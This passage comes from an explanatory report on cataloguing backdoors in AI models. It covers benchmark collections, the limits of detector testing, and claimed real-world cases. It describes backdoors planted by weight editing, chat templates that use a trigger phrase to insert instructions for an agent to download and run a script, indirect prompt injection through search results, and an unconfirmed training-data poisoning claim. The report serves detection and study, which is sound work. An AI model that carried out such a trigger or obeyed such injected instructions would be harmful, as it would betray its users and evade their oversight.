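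NIST also offers 28,235 models that it did not use in the official rounds. More than half come from a single round on the sentiment of reviews. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, some were extras, while others were not accurate enough or had backdoors that worked too rarely. NIST warns that these models may be unfit for their stated purpose. They could be useful for measuring false alarms, because badly trained clean models caused many of the false alarms in TrojAI. A user would have to read the metadata to learn why NIST left out each one.

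BackdoorLLM covers more ways of planting a backdoor, including editing the weights and putting manipulated examples of reasoning in the prompt. But Li and colleagues tested defenses only against the five attacks that poison training data, because they found no public defenses for the others. A blank in their results can therefore mean that they found no defense to test.

They also recorded attacks that failed. One method edits the weights directly. Its success rate on a sentiment test was 99.5% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but only 60.7% with Llama 3 8B, where the rate without the trigger was already 48.1%. Li and colleagues concluded that larger models are more resilient to this kind of attack. But the seven-neuron edit in *Lazare, veni foras* later worked almost every time in a model just as large, so the earlier failure should be catalogued as a limitation of one editing method.

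ToxScreen includes a matched clean model for every configuration, so users can check whether a detector reacts to the backdoor or just to the fine-tuning. It also shows that pruning can backfire as a repair. Pruning half of the attention heads or feed-forward layers lowered the attack success rate of the negative-tone backdoors from 46% to about 26%, but pruning 90% raised it to between 61% and 81%, even though the models then scored no better than chance on a general exam. ToxScreen has none of the triggers that Hughes and colleagues say are most dangerous, which depend on a model's awareness of its situation.

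ATLAS, which the US nonprofit MITRE maintains, describes how attackers proceed and gives examples from real incidents and researchers' exercises. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by properties such as the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Both provide shared names for attacks, which a catalogue could use in its first two fields, but neither shows how often a particular scanner misses a particular trigger.

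Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, record harm that somebody noticed. This makes them a natural place to look for accidental faults, such as a classifier that fails on one group of people, but a poor source for backdoors, because the victims of a backdoor that works as intended may notice nothing to report.

These collections also measure success differently, so their figures are hard to combine. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a 2026 US research agenda, still lists formal taxonomies of attacks, uniform metrics and realistic benchmark suites as things researchers need to develop.

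### 300 models out of 900 million

Even a very large collection covers few of the possible cases. For the February 2021 image round, Reese and colleagues counted about 900 million possible combinations of settings such as the architecture, the training data and the properties of the trigger. They analyzed around 300 models, or one in three million. Training one such classifier takes 5 to 10 hours on an A100, a processor made for AI, so training all 900 million on a single A100 would take at least 500,000 years.

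The tiny fraction is not a problem in itself, because the margin of error depends on the size of the sample, not on the number of possible models. If the 300 models were a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality would put a detector's average accuracy on them within about 8 percentage points of its average over all 900 million.

What a small sample misses is unusual combinations. Nine hundred million possibilities are roughly what 30 yes-or-no settings produce, since $2^{30}$ is about 1.07 billion. If each setting is equally likely to be on or off, the expected number of models among the 300 that have $k$ particular settings is

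$$\frac{300}{2^k}.$$

The expected number of matching models in the sample is 150 for one setting, about 38 for three, about 9 for five and 0.3 for ten, so there is a 75% chance that the sample contains no model matching all ten. If a detector fails only when ten conditions coincide, the round would probably not reveal it. An attacker who can experiment with the detector could search for that combination.

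The 900 million possible models also include only variations that the designers thought of. The image triggers in TrojAI were patterns of pixels and photo filters, sometimes with an added requirement such as a particular texture or place in the picture. A detector that succeeded on all of these models would still be untested on a trigger like the hats that Khaddaj and colleagues added to photographs of cats.

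A catalogue can make both gaps visible. Anyone can sort the entries by trigger, behavior and training method and see which combinations have no entries. TrojAI's evaluators tried something similar within a round, using a statistical method for unbalanced data to help choose which missing configurations to train next. Such methods can't identify a kind of trigger that has no field yet, so the format has to allow for new kinds.

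### Cases in the wild

Researchers created the backdoored models in TrojAI, BackdoorLLM and ToxScreen. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone planting a backdoor in the weights of a released model in order to use it. Accidental faults, however, have turned up in ordinary models, including leaked test questions, memorized novels and natural triggers.

The best evidence comes from Reese and colleagues, who wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". They add that TrojAI's detection methods, when applied to models from public repositories, had not identified coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. They do not take this as a guarantee of safety.

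Several reports seem to contradict them. A confirmed case would need evidence that the behavior comes from the weights alone, that it depends on a trigger, and that the person who planted it was not just demonstrating the danger.

PoisonGPT, a model that spread a falsehood, should be catalogued as a demonstration. Its makers were researchers who uploaded it to a public site under a misleading name to show that this was possible. AISLE, which sells security products, cites it to support the claim that the danger of models with hidden triggers has "already happened in the wild".

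Many other reports concern malicious software in model files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this software from behavior that a model has learned, and recommends ordinary malware scanners for detecting the software. News reports often call both "backdoors". The Next Web (2026) uses the word for malicious models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. It reports that the security company Protect AI had examined more than four million models there and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3% of the models. A suspicious file is not necessarily malicious, and the count does not measure hidden rules in the weights.

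A case from November 2026 comes closer to the definition. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five were in GGUF, a file format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file also contains a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads.

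In one group of models, the template checked the user's message for a trigger phrase and, if it appeared, inserted a false instruction for an agent to download and run a script. In another group, the attacker had added a malicious program to the end of the file, where model-loading software never reads it. Days later, the attacker changed the template to make the model begin its answers with a command that unpacks the program.

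Tested with the trigger phrase, the models would appear to have a backdoor, because they answer normally until the phrase appears. But the weights are harmless, and replacing the template removes the fault completely. A catalogue should therefore record under "how it arose" whether a fault lies in the weights, the template or other software. The report is one researcher's work on a security project's blog, so for now it is a lead, though it publishes identifying details of the files so that others can check it. The scan looked only at templates and hidden bytes, so it could not have found a backdoor in the weights.

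Other claims concern text that someone planted on the internet. In one, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous and well-known breaker of chatbot safeguards, got the Chinese model Qwen to produce obscene song lyrics in response to a key phrase. Some observers attributed this to poisoned training data. A researcher at the security company Cato Networks told The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* that the model had fetched the text with its search tool. If so, the attack was an indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model reads while working and leaves its weights unchanged.

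The strongest claim is in Lakera's *Training Data Poisoning*, which reports that a DeepSeek reasoning model learned a backdoor from text hidden in code on GitHub, and that the trigger worked months later without internet access. If this is true, outsiders planted a backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. However, Lakera is another security vendor, and the case comes from *Poison in the Pipeline*, in which Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report on their own exploit.

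Independent testers could check the claim by running the released weights without a search tool and comparing the responses to the trigger phrase with those to similar phrases that nobody planted. They should also try the same prompts on a model from before the text appeared online. Only a clear difference both between the phrases and between the models would point to the planted text. Until someone publishes such a test, a catalogue should list the case as unconfirmed.

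Reese and colleagues also mention real attacks on AI systems that involved no known trigger. Spammers have gradually shifted what Gmail's filter treats as spam, and an intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. Both cases show that people outside research have reasons to tamper with models and sometimes have the opportunity.

Finding no confirmed backdoors is only weak evidence that none exist. Suppose someone scans 1,000 randomly chosen public models with a detector that catches half of all backdoors, investigates every alarm and finds nothing. At 95% confidence, the share of backdoored models could be as high as 0.6%. On a site with 3.27 million repositories, that would be almost 20,000 of them.
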